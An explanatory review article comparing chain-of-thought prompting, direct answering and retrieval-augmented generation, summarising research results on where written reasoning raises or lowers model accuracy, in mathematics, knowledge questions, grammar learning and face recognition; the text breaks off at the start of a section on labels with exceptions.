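# When chain-of-thought prompting does worse than direct answering, and how retrieval compares

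## What direct answering, chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next words well. A user sends the model a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and the model writes a reply.

In direct answering, the model answers a question without writing out any reasoning first. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, or shows it example questions answered with written reasoning. The reasoning the model writes is called the chain of thought. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages related to the question and gives them to the model along with the question.

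Chain-of-thought prompting takes more time and computing than direct answering. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for users of its Claude models, customers pay for the reasoning as they pay for the reply, even when they never see it. Retrieval needs a collection of documents and a way to search it. More text before the answer doesn't always mean more correct answers, so these additions aren't always justified. On some questions, including some easy ones, a model that reasons first does worse than the same model answering directly.

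### Two questions under four prompts

The table below uses a word problem and a factual question to show how the methods differ. The word problem is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The factual question is who the 10th king of Nepal was. It comes from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models recall facts. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. The last column shows which replies are real and which are invented to illustrate the format.

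| Apples: method | What the model receives | Reply | Origin of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | The question and "Give only the answer" | 27 (wrong) | Wei and colleagues, whose prompt also held a solved example with its answer alone |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | A solved problem about tennis balls with its working (5 balls and 2 cans of 3, so 5 + 6 = 11), then the question | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 | Wei and colleagues, shortened |
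| "Let's think step by step" | The question, then that sentence | Lunch leaves 3 apples. Six more make 9 | Invented |
| Retrieval | Passages about school kitchens and apple storage, then the question | 27 (wrong) | Invented |

| Nepal: method | What the model receives | Reply | Origin of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | The question and "Give only the answer" | Jitari Malla (wrong) | Gekhman and colleagues, with the model's reasoning switched off |
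| Few-shot chain-of-thought | A solved question about the third planet (Mercury, Venus, so Earth), then the question | Prithvi Narayan Shah came first, Mahendra ninth and Birendra tenth, so Birendra | Invented |
| "Let's think step by step" | The question, then that sentence | A list of ten kings, then Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev | Gekhman and colleagues, with reasoning switched on and no such sentence |
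| Retrieval | An encyclopedia passage that names Birendra as the tenth king, then the question | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev | Invented |

The wrong answer of 27 came from a 2022 model. The two prompts that Wei and colleagues compared differ only in whether the solved example about tennis balls includes its working. Neither prompt tells the model to reason; the model follows the form of the example.

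Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence could replace the examples. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt contains all of that text followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as adding no sentence.

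Retrieval doesn't help with the apples question, which already contains every number the model needs. For the king of Nepal question, it gives the model a passage to read, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Without the passage, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights. Researchers call an answer based only on this knowledge closed-book.

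### Why the text before the answer matters

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each token on the whole prompt and everything it has written so far, so any reasoning it writes before the answer becomes input to the answer, along with the user's question.

This explains how reasoning can help with the apples problem. A model that answers directly has to write the total immediately after the question, so it must do both the subtraction and the addition internally. Anthropic describes such a model as having no scratch work and no opportunity to check itself or change approach. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, the model only has to add 3 + 6. When Wei and colleagues had models write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answering, so the order matters.

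The same mechanism lets bad reasoning spoil a good answer. Kojima and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, for which the correct option is "child's room". The model chose that option when asked directly. When asked to think step by step, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and that a toy car is therefore likely to be in a house, which was also an option. Each statement is plausible, but the task was to choose the best option, and the second step led the model from the most specific place to a vaguer one, which it then treated as the conclusion. Kojima and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic, where the model sometimes reached the right number, continued with unnecessary steps and ended on a wrong one.

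False statements in the reasoning also reduce accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues sampled many replies to each factual question and checked the facts in the reasoning with a web search. Replies with a false statement in their reasoning were less often correct, even compared with other replies to the same question.

### The retrieval pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and jointly trained the question encoder and the model that writes the answer. Most systems now called retrieval-augmented generation skip the joint training. They add the retrieved passages to the prompt of an existing model, as Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*.

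Before any question arrives, the builder of the system gathers documents and splits them into passages, which form the knowledge base. Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A separate, smaller model called an encoder then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The builder stores the embeddings in an index.

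An encoder also converts each question into an embedding, and vector search looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness with the inner product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) and a passage on the kings of Nepal at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A passage on apple storage at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the search would rank the passage on Nepal higher. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and scoring millions of passages for every question is slow. Lewis and colleagues, like many builders since, used a faster approximate search, which can miss a close passage.

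The system then adds the few highest-scoring passages to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer token by token as before. For this to work, the knowledge base must contain the fact, the search must rank the right passage among the few it returns, and the model must use that passage. Asai and colleagues list susceptibility to irrelevant text as a known weakness of simply adding passages to the prompt.

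Retrieved passages and written reasoning both influence the answer as text that comes before it. An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues on the Nepal question illustrates this. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the rest, including the earlier kings, to the same model with its reasoning switched off. The model answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. This is only one question, but it helps show how the methods differ. Reasoning can supply only what the model's own weights can produce, whereas a retrieved passage can contain a fact that the weights never held.

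### The CoT gain

To say whether reasoning helped, researchers compare two accuracies on the same questions. The CoT gain is

CoT gain = accuracy with chain-of-thought − accuracy with a direct answer,

in percentage points. A negative gain means that reasoning hurt. Five of the question sets that Kojima and colleagues ran, all with the same model and the same added sentence, show how widely it can vary:

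| Question set | Kind of question | Direct answer | Step by step | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in several steps | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 |
| SingleEq | Easier arithmetic | 74.6% | 78.0% | +3.4 |
| AddSub | Easier arithmetic | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 68.8% | 64.6% | −4.2 |

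The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is its accuracy minus the accuracy of direct answering, so anything that changes direct accuracy can change the gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues measured a direct accuracy of 12.7% with one answer cue and 54.3% with another. Accuracy with reasoning hardly changed (54.8% and 52.3%), so the gain was +42.1 points with the first cue and −2.0 with the second. Guessing would score about half, which suggests that the 12.7% mostly reflects replies in an unusable form. The problem persists with better models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that the gain also depends on whether researchers merely request a direct answer or force one.

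### Three meanings of "simple"

People often say that chain-of-thought prompting is wasted on simple questions, or harmful to them, but they use "simple" in at least three senses. A question can be simple because it takes few steps, because it concerns a familiar fact, or because the model already answers it correctly nearly every time. These properties often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

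The question about the king of Nepal needs only one fact and no calculation. Researchers call this a single-hop question, while a multi-hop question requires combining several facts. Yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that Gekhman and colleagues tested, got it wrong when it answered directly.

Familiarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can state this fact when asked about the band but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The two questions involve the same fact and the same number of steps, and differ only in direction.

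A model can also be reliable when it directly answers a question that takes several steps. Wei and colleagues told models that a coin lies heads up, that one person flips it and that another does not, and asked whether it is still heads up. To answer, a model has to track the coin from person to person. PaLM 540B, Google's largest model in the study, solved such questions with a direct answer, but not when they involved more people than the examples in the prompt. Whether a question is simple in this sense therefore depends on the model too, and a slightly longer question may not be simple for the same model.

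If a model answers 98% of a set of questions correctly without reasoning, reasoning can raise its accuracy by at most 2 points but could lower it by as many as 98. A small drop on such a set could come from a few slips, so it would be weak evidence about whether reasoning suits that kind of question. A drop on few-step questions that the model often misses is much stronger evidence, because reasoning had room to help there.

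### Models that reason by default

In 2022, users had to prompt a model to reason. Developers now train reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer, even without being prompted to. Users can turn this reasoning off in some models. Gekhman and colleagues used such models so that they could compare the same weights on the same question with and without reasoning, keeping everything else fixed.

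The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing from top models. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that set the reasoning effort to "none", and Anthropic rejects attempts to disable reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Google's flagship is similar, according to Ariel and colleagues. The amount of reasoning still varies with the task. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and Claude may skip reasoning on a simple request. The question of whether to prompt for reasoning is now partly about when to turn it off, if the model allows that, and how well the model adjusts its reasoning to the task.

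Prompting still has some effect on models with built-in reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added an instruction to think step by step to the prompts of four reasoning models. Recall of facts improved slightly, by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of trivia and search questions for GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell in three models. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the 2022 results, perhaps because the models' training had covered mathematical reasoning thoroughly but neglected the recall of facts.

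In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025), Zayne Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. In the same year, Liu and colleagues reported that it lowered accuracy on tasks with an artificial grammar, and lowered it more for strong models. Gekhman and colleagues hold that reasoning helps even with recalling single facts, where there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues offer a possible explanation, since the models they tested had stored many facts that they could not state immediately. Asai and colleagues argue instead that weights are an unreliable and quickly outdated store, so a model should get its facts from external documents. Much of the disagreement over whether to use reasoning or retrieval for facts is about why a model misses them. Reasoning may bring out a fact that is in the weights, but it cannot supply one that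 was never there, except by a lucky inference from other facts.

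## The view that chain-of-thought helps mainly on mathematics and logic

The gain from written reasoning was uneven from the start. When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, PaLM 540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, once the eight solved examples in its prompt included their working. OpenAI's GPT-3 gained 31 points and its Codex model 43. On easier arithmetic the gain mostly disappeared. PaLM 540B also answered MAWPS, a collection of word problems with four subsets:

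| MAWPS subset | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one operation) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.0 |
| AddSub | 93.9% | 91.9% | −2.0 |
| SingleEq | 86.5% | 92.3% | +5.8 |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 42.2% | 94.7% | +52.5 |

Wei and colleagues say the gains were small because the model had little room to improve, as it already scored 90% or more on the three easy subsets. Its direct accuracy on SingleEq was actually 86.5%, but this fits their explanation, because SingleEq is also the easy subset where reasoning still helped.

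Wei et al. (2022) expected chain-of-thought to help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and direct accuracy barely improves as models grow. The larger PaLM models met all three conditions on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, its direct accuracy rose from 4.9% to 9.6% to 17.9%, while its accuracy with chain-of-thought rose from 4.1% to 29.9% to 56.9%. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought than with direct answering, because small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

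None of these conditions requires a task to be mathematical. Wei and colleagues thought chain-of-thought prompting could in principle apply to any task that people solve by reasoning in language, and some of their other results supported this. PaLM 540B gained 16 points on working out dates and 15 on judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible. On CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge, it gained only 2 points, and GPT-3 lost 6. These results left it unclear whether the number of steps or the kind of step determines the gain.

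### 110 papers and 14 models

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) argued in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (ICLR 2025) that chain-of-thought helps a lot on symbolic problems and little or not at all on others. They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. By this definition, "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, because there is no agreed formalism for it.

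The study began with a meta-analysis, which pooled results that others had published. It covered the 110 papers, out of 4,642 at three 2024 conferences, that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These gave 1,218 comparisons. The meta-analysis excluded methods that query the model several times or give it tools. Where a paper tried several prompts, the meta-analysis used the best one for chain-of-thought and the best one for direct answering.

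Chain-of-thought added 14.2 points on average on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point difference as an improvement. A fair test would give direct answering as much computation as chain-of-thought uses, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts.

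Because pooled results come from many different set-ups, *To CoT or not to CoT?* also reports its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, using zero-shot prompts. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Category | Examples | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
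| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission questions | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, PIQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K but fell from 74.9% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA. Qwen 2 72B dropped from 69.0% to 56.3% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, though the 14 models together showed no clear change there. The mathematics row would be higher without GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the paper classifies as mathematics. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA with either method, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

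One weakness of the argument is how it treats outliers. When Sprague and colleagues found large published gains outside mathematics and logic, they often judged the task to be symbolic. A navigation task turned out to depend on counting steps, and a set of moral scenarios asked two questions at once, so the model had to combine two answers. These readings are plausible, but the claim is hard to refute if counterexamples can be reclassified as symbolic. A test that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of what a task is like would be better.

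### The equals-sign test

MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, and chain-of-thought prompting raised models' scores on it by a few points. Sprague and colleagues sorted its questions by whether the question or the model's written reasoning contained an equals sign. They did the same for MMLU Pro, a harder version.

Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's MMLU score by 4.2 points overall. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.3% of the total and contributed 2.4 of those points, while the other 89.7% contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by its share of the questions gives a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign (2.4 ÷ 0.103) and 2 points on those without (1.8 ÷ 0.897).

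The paper's headline figure is that up to 95% of the MMLU gain from chain-of-thought comes from questions or replies with an equals sign, but across the 14 models the share ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B, the weakest, to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro, where around 40% of the questions involve an equals sign, the share was higher and more consistent, with a median of about 89% and only one model below 79%.

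The equals sign often appears in questions whose subject label doesn't suggest it. Llama 3.1 8B gained 16 points from chain-of-thought on the business questions in MMLU Pro, and on inspection many of these turned out to involve calculations about money.

The feature came from a simple classifier trained on part of the same two exams, so the test isn't an independent check. The classifier also looks at the reasoning as well as the question, so a user can't use it to decide beforehand whether to ask for reasoning. Still, in the test, reasoning usually helped when a model ended up calculating and mostly didn't otherwise.

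### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divided symbolic problem-solving into planning and execution to find out why reasoning helps with it. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, and execution works out the answer from it. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says a crowd has 48 people and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning is recognising that the true number is 48 ÷ 1.2, and execution is calculating that this equals 40.

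They compared five few-shot set-ups. In three of them the model first wrote a plan, which was a short Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. It then either gave the answer straight from the plan, or worked through the plan step by step, or handed it to an external solver, meaning a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover. These are the results for GPT-4o Mini:

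| Set-up | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (easier deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then step-by-step working | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then external solver | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

ContextHub and FOLIO are logic sets. GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers substituted.

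On GSM8K, GPT-4o Mini's plans were evidently good, because Python got 90.5% of the answers right from them. When the model had to state the answer immediately after its plan, it got only 39.3% right. It could usually set up the problem, but it often needed to write out the steps to calculate the answer correctly.

Accuracy with chain-of-thought fell from 94.2% to 52.2% on GSM8K-Hard, where larger numbers make each step harder to compute. Accuracy with the external solver fell by only 20 points, to 70.4%. Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so the larger numbers must have caused some other trouble as well. From results like these, Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is a poor but universal approximation to a symbolic solver, meaning that it makes mistakes but accepts any problem you can put into words.

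Two older experiments by Wei and colleagues fit this account. In the first, LaMDA 137B wrote only an equation before its answer, which is close to a plan followed by a direct answer. This didn't help on GSM8K (5.4%, against 6.5% for a direct answer), though it did help on sets of one-step and two-step problems. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are too hard to translate straight into an equation, which may well have been true for a 2022 model. The 2024 models could do the translation and still failed, which suggests that their difficulty was in execution. In the second experiment, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation. It did about as well as with a direct answer, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain from chain-of-thought.

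The conclusion is weaker for logic. On ContextHub, a plan followed by a direct answer gave GPT-4o Mini most of the gain from chain-of-thought. For Llama 3.1 8B, the plan alone raised accuracy from 23.0% to 55.8%, against 73.0% with chain-of-thought. Much of the gain on this dataset therefore came from the formal specification. On FOLIO, the external solver did no better than a direct answer, partly because it couldn't run a quarter of GPT-4o Mini's plans and random guesses were used in those cases.

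Even on GSM8K, most of the mistakes that remained in 2022 weren't arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues corrected every calculation in PaLM 540B's reasoning with a calculator, accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. A large model mostly gets the arithmetic right when it writes out small steps, but it still misreads problems.

### Exceptions outside mathematics

Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gains in their three weaker categories were larger than chance would produce. Of 182 comparisons, covering 14 models and 13 datasets, 59 showed a significant gain under a strict threshold. MMLU and MMLU Pro accounted for 26 of these. About half of the others were scattered across datasets and models, and the rest came from two datasets designed to need several steps. Ten models gained significantly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and six did on MuSR, which contains long murder mysteries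 and similar puzzles. GPT-4o, for example, went from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries. The rule is therefore too strict if it says that only calculation benefits, because combining many clues from a long text can benefit too.

Adding solved examples to the prompt changed little, except in the part of MuSR that asks how to allocate people to tasks. There, without examples, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2% with reasoning and 66.8% with direct answering. With a solved example, it scored 89.2% with reasoning and 63.6% with direct answering. The paper suggests that the last step of the puzzle may be hard to describe in an instruction but easy to show. So when reasoning brings no gain, it can mean that the model didn't know which procedure to follow, and reasoning might still help.

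Hebenstreit and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested whether better-worded prompts would bring out gains on ordinary knowledge questions. In early 2023 they tried ten zero-shot prompts on six models. One prompt was just the question, and others asked for a plan, a rephrasing, a critique of the model's own answer, or a dialogue between a professor and a student. The questions came from six multiple-choice datasets on common sense, science and medicine, none on mathematics. The researchers scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the correct answers, so that datasets with different numbers of options could be compared.

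GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the bare question and 0.83 with the best prompt, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Averaged over all six models, the bare question scored 0.49, the best prompt 0.54, and the dialogue prompt 0.47. Hebenstreit and colleagues call the gains robust, which seems generous given that they used only 33 questions from each set and the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. The clearest gain was on StrategyQA, one of the exceptions Sprague and colleagues also found, where "Let's think step by step" raised the average from 0.24 to 0.46. On elementary science questions, the same sentence lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.79.

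There are other reasons to be careful with the 2024 results. Most of the datasets outside mathematics are multiple choice, where a model can pick the right option after faulty reasoning. If models had memorised some answers from their training data, direct answering would look better than it should, and the measured gain from chain-of-thought would shrink. Ariel and colleagues found that many models reason even when told not to, which would also shrink the gain. Sprague and colleagues checked for this and found that the models' direct replies nearly always reached the answer within the first 60 characters.

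### Newer models

Later tests also found much larger gains from chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics than on other kinds of questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared chain-of-thought with direct answering on three models, using 800 questions from each of four sets. The average gain was 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The study set out to test whether reasoning would lower accuracy on sets like the last two, but accuracy there never fell, and the gains ranged from zero to 4.6 points. On HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues also measured a small median gain of 0.7 points.

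Programming fits the rule less well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that, compared with direct answering, chain-of-thought changed the three models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, by −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2 points. Qwen-7B did worse, solving 74.4% of the problems directly and 45.7% with reasoning. Code is highly formal, so chain-of-thought doesn't always help on symbolic tasks. Model size seems to matter here, much as it did in 2022.

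Reasoning can also fail on simple character manipulation, another symbolic task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models with their reasoning mode on and off, on tasks such as finding the longest string in a list. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. Reasoning mode made no difference for Gemma4-31B. The study's explanation is that the models could already do these tasks, so reasoning mostly added variation in answer format. This fits the headroom condition from 2022, although the 2024 rule would predict that reasoning helps on such tasks.

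Models trained to reason pose a harder challenge to the rule, because their gains extend further. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' replies, with and without reasoning. On items about reasoning, only the reasoning mode was right in 16.6% of cases and only the direct mode in 1.7%, a net gain of about 15 points. On ordinary chat the net gain was under 1 point, and both modes were right 93% of the time. But on difficult chat comparisons, reasoning corrected 22.5% of cases that the direct mode got wrong. The difficulty of these comparisons came from subtle or ambiguous judgements and had little to do with calculation.

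*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks mix several abilities, measured how much models improved when moved from a low to a high reasoning setting. On a scale shared by model ability and question difficulty, scores rose by 0.67 for puzzles, 0.69 for planning and 0.72 for lateral thinking, compared with 0.33 for geography, 0.34 for biology and 0.37 for web search. No type of question got worse on average. Knowledge questions gained about half as much as reasoning questions, whereas Sprague and colleagues (2024) found almost no gain outside mathematics and logic. However, *GIM* compares some reasoning with more of it, so it can't show how much the first few steps help.

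Sprague and colleagues didn't know whether teaching models particular ways of deliberating, such as process of elimination, would make reasoning more useful on non-symbolic questions, or whether the models' original training data imposed a fundamental limit. The GIM results favour the first possibility, at least for hard questions. Reasoning still helps little on easy questions and on tasks that mostly require looking. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, found that reasoning made little difference on perception tasks and sometimes lowered accuracy.

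The effect of chain-of-thought prompting has changed most in mathematics, because reasoning models work through problems without being told to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) compared prompts on mathematical problems and argues that a prescribed reasoning format can now conflict with how such a model would reason on its own. On this account, the written steps matter as much as ever, but the prompt is no longer needed to produce them.

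## The view that writing out reasoning harms learning from examples and recognition

Sprague and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought does little outside mathematics and logic. Other researchers go further, claiming that written reasoning makes models clearly worse at some tasks, mainly those that involve learning a pattern from examples or recognising something seen before. Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for such tasks in psychology, where many experiments show people doing worse after they put their thinking into words. Their 2024 paper, *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

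They chose six tasks and expected models to share only three of the human failures. Those three seem to come from language itself, so a model that reasons in words should have the same trouble. The other three depend on limits or abilities that people have and models lack.

| Task | Expected loss in models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings follow a hidden pattern | Yes | Words describe complex patterns badly |
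| Recognising a face | Yes | Words capture fine visual detail badly |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Yes | Explaining favours broad, simple rules |
| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | No | Models have seen a lot of formal logic, and the people in the experiment had no training in it |
| Judging how far a cup can tilt before it spills | No | People do better by imagining the movement, which models probably can't do |
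| Choosing the best of four apartments from many statements | No | People run out of memory, while a model can reread every statement |

Liu and colleagues don't claim that models think as people do. They used the human results as a guide to where chain-of-thought might fail.

### Strings from a hidden grammar

The first task uses finite-state grammars, which are small networks of points joined by arrows. Each arrow has a letter on it, and following the arrows from start to finish spells out a string. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars with six points each. For each grammar, they showed the model 15 strings, without the network, and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 44 test strings did and the other half had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%.

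The two prompts differed only in the last line, which asked the model either to answer only "Yes" or "No" or to reason first.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 61.95% | −6.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |
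| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |

GPT-4o scored far higher than the other models when it answered directly, but when it wrote out its reasoning, it fell behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was less than 3 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The weakest models lost little because they were already close to guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small gain was not statistically significant.

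OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model whose reasoning users couldn't switch off, scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. The paper's headline loss of 36.3 points is the gap between these two models, rather than between one model's scores with and without CoT. However, GPT-4o scored only 62.5% on the subset when it reasoned, which suggests that reasoning accounts for most of the gap.

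In one problem that GPT-4o got wrong, it had to judge whether the string DGBDQC followed the grammar, which it does. It wrote that the string had six letters while all the examples had seven, and answered no. But nine of the 15 examples had fewer than seven letters. Checking only whether each pair of neighbouring letters occurs in the examples would have worked better, because all five pairs in DGBDQC (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) do.

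Neighbouring pairs are generally a good clue, because each arrow in the network can lead only to certain others. But when Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to use them, its accuracy with reasoning on the subset rose only to 68.4%. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning and votes for the best, reached 64.6%.

Simplifying the grammar removed the loss only when the network had three points, where both methods scored 100%. With five points, accuracy was 88.6% with direct answers and 76.6% with reasoning, and with four points it was 83.7% and 66.5%.

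### Faces and other images

In a 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of eight similar faces. Those who had written a description of him succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had done something else. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. It also affects memory for colours, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

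Liu and colleagues showed models a face and asked which of five other images showed the same person. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of all six models, significantly for five. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, whether they reasoned or answered directly, so their losses mean little.

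Reasoning may hurt here because the model turns the face into words that fit all five candidates, but a second test suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 easier problems in which the faces had different descriptions, so words should have been enough to tell them apart. Accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% with reasoning, a larger loss than on the harder problems.

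Verbal overshadowing can only happen if an image gives the model something that its own description leaves out. Other evidence on whether this happens is mixed, and the answer may vary with the kind of image. The models in *Modal Aphasia* (2025) learned made-up names for shapes, colours and other visual features. They could draw the right feature when given its name, but often couldn't describe it. One of them, Janus-Pro, described shapes more accurately than other features, but was still right only about 23% of the time. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that models matched shapes about as well from written descriptions as from the images themselves.

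*Look Light, Think Heavy* tested a wider range of image tasks on 14 models that weren't trained to reason. On average, chain-of-thought lowered performance by 4.6 points on visual grounding (finding the object that a phrase refers to), 4.8 on counting objects and 3.3 on questions that combine an image with outside knowledge. It raised performance by 6.1 points on mathematics, 2.9 on science and 4.9 on questions about several images. On the questions about several images, models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions, so putting images into words can help models compare them.

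The study also found that reasoning models went back to check the image less and less as their reasoning went on, while doubts about their own argument appeared most often around the middle. In one model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, shifted from the image to the reasoning. This could explain why reasoning hurts performance on tasks that mostly require looking at the image, although the shift alone doesn't prove that it caused the errors.

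### Labels with exceptions

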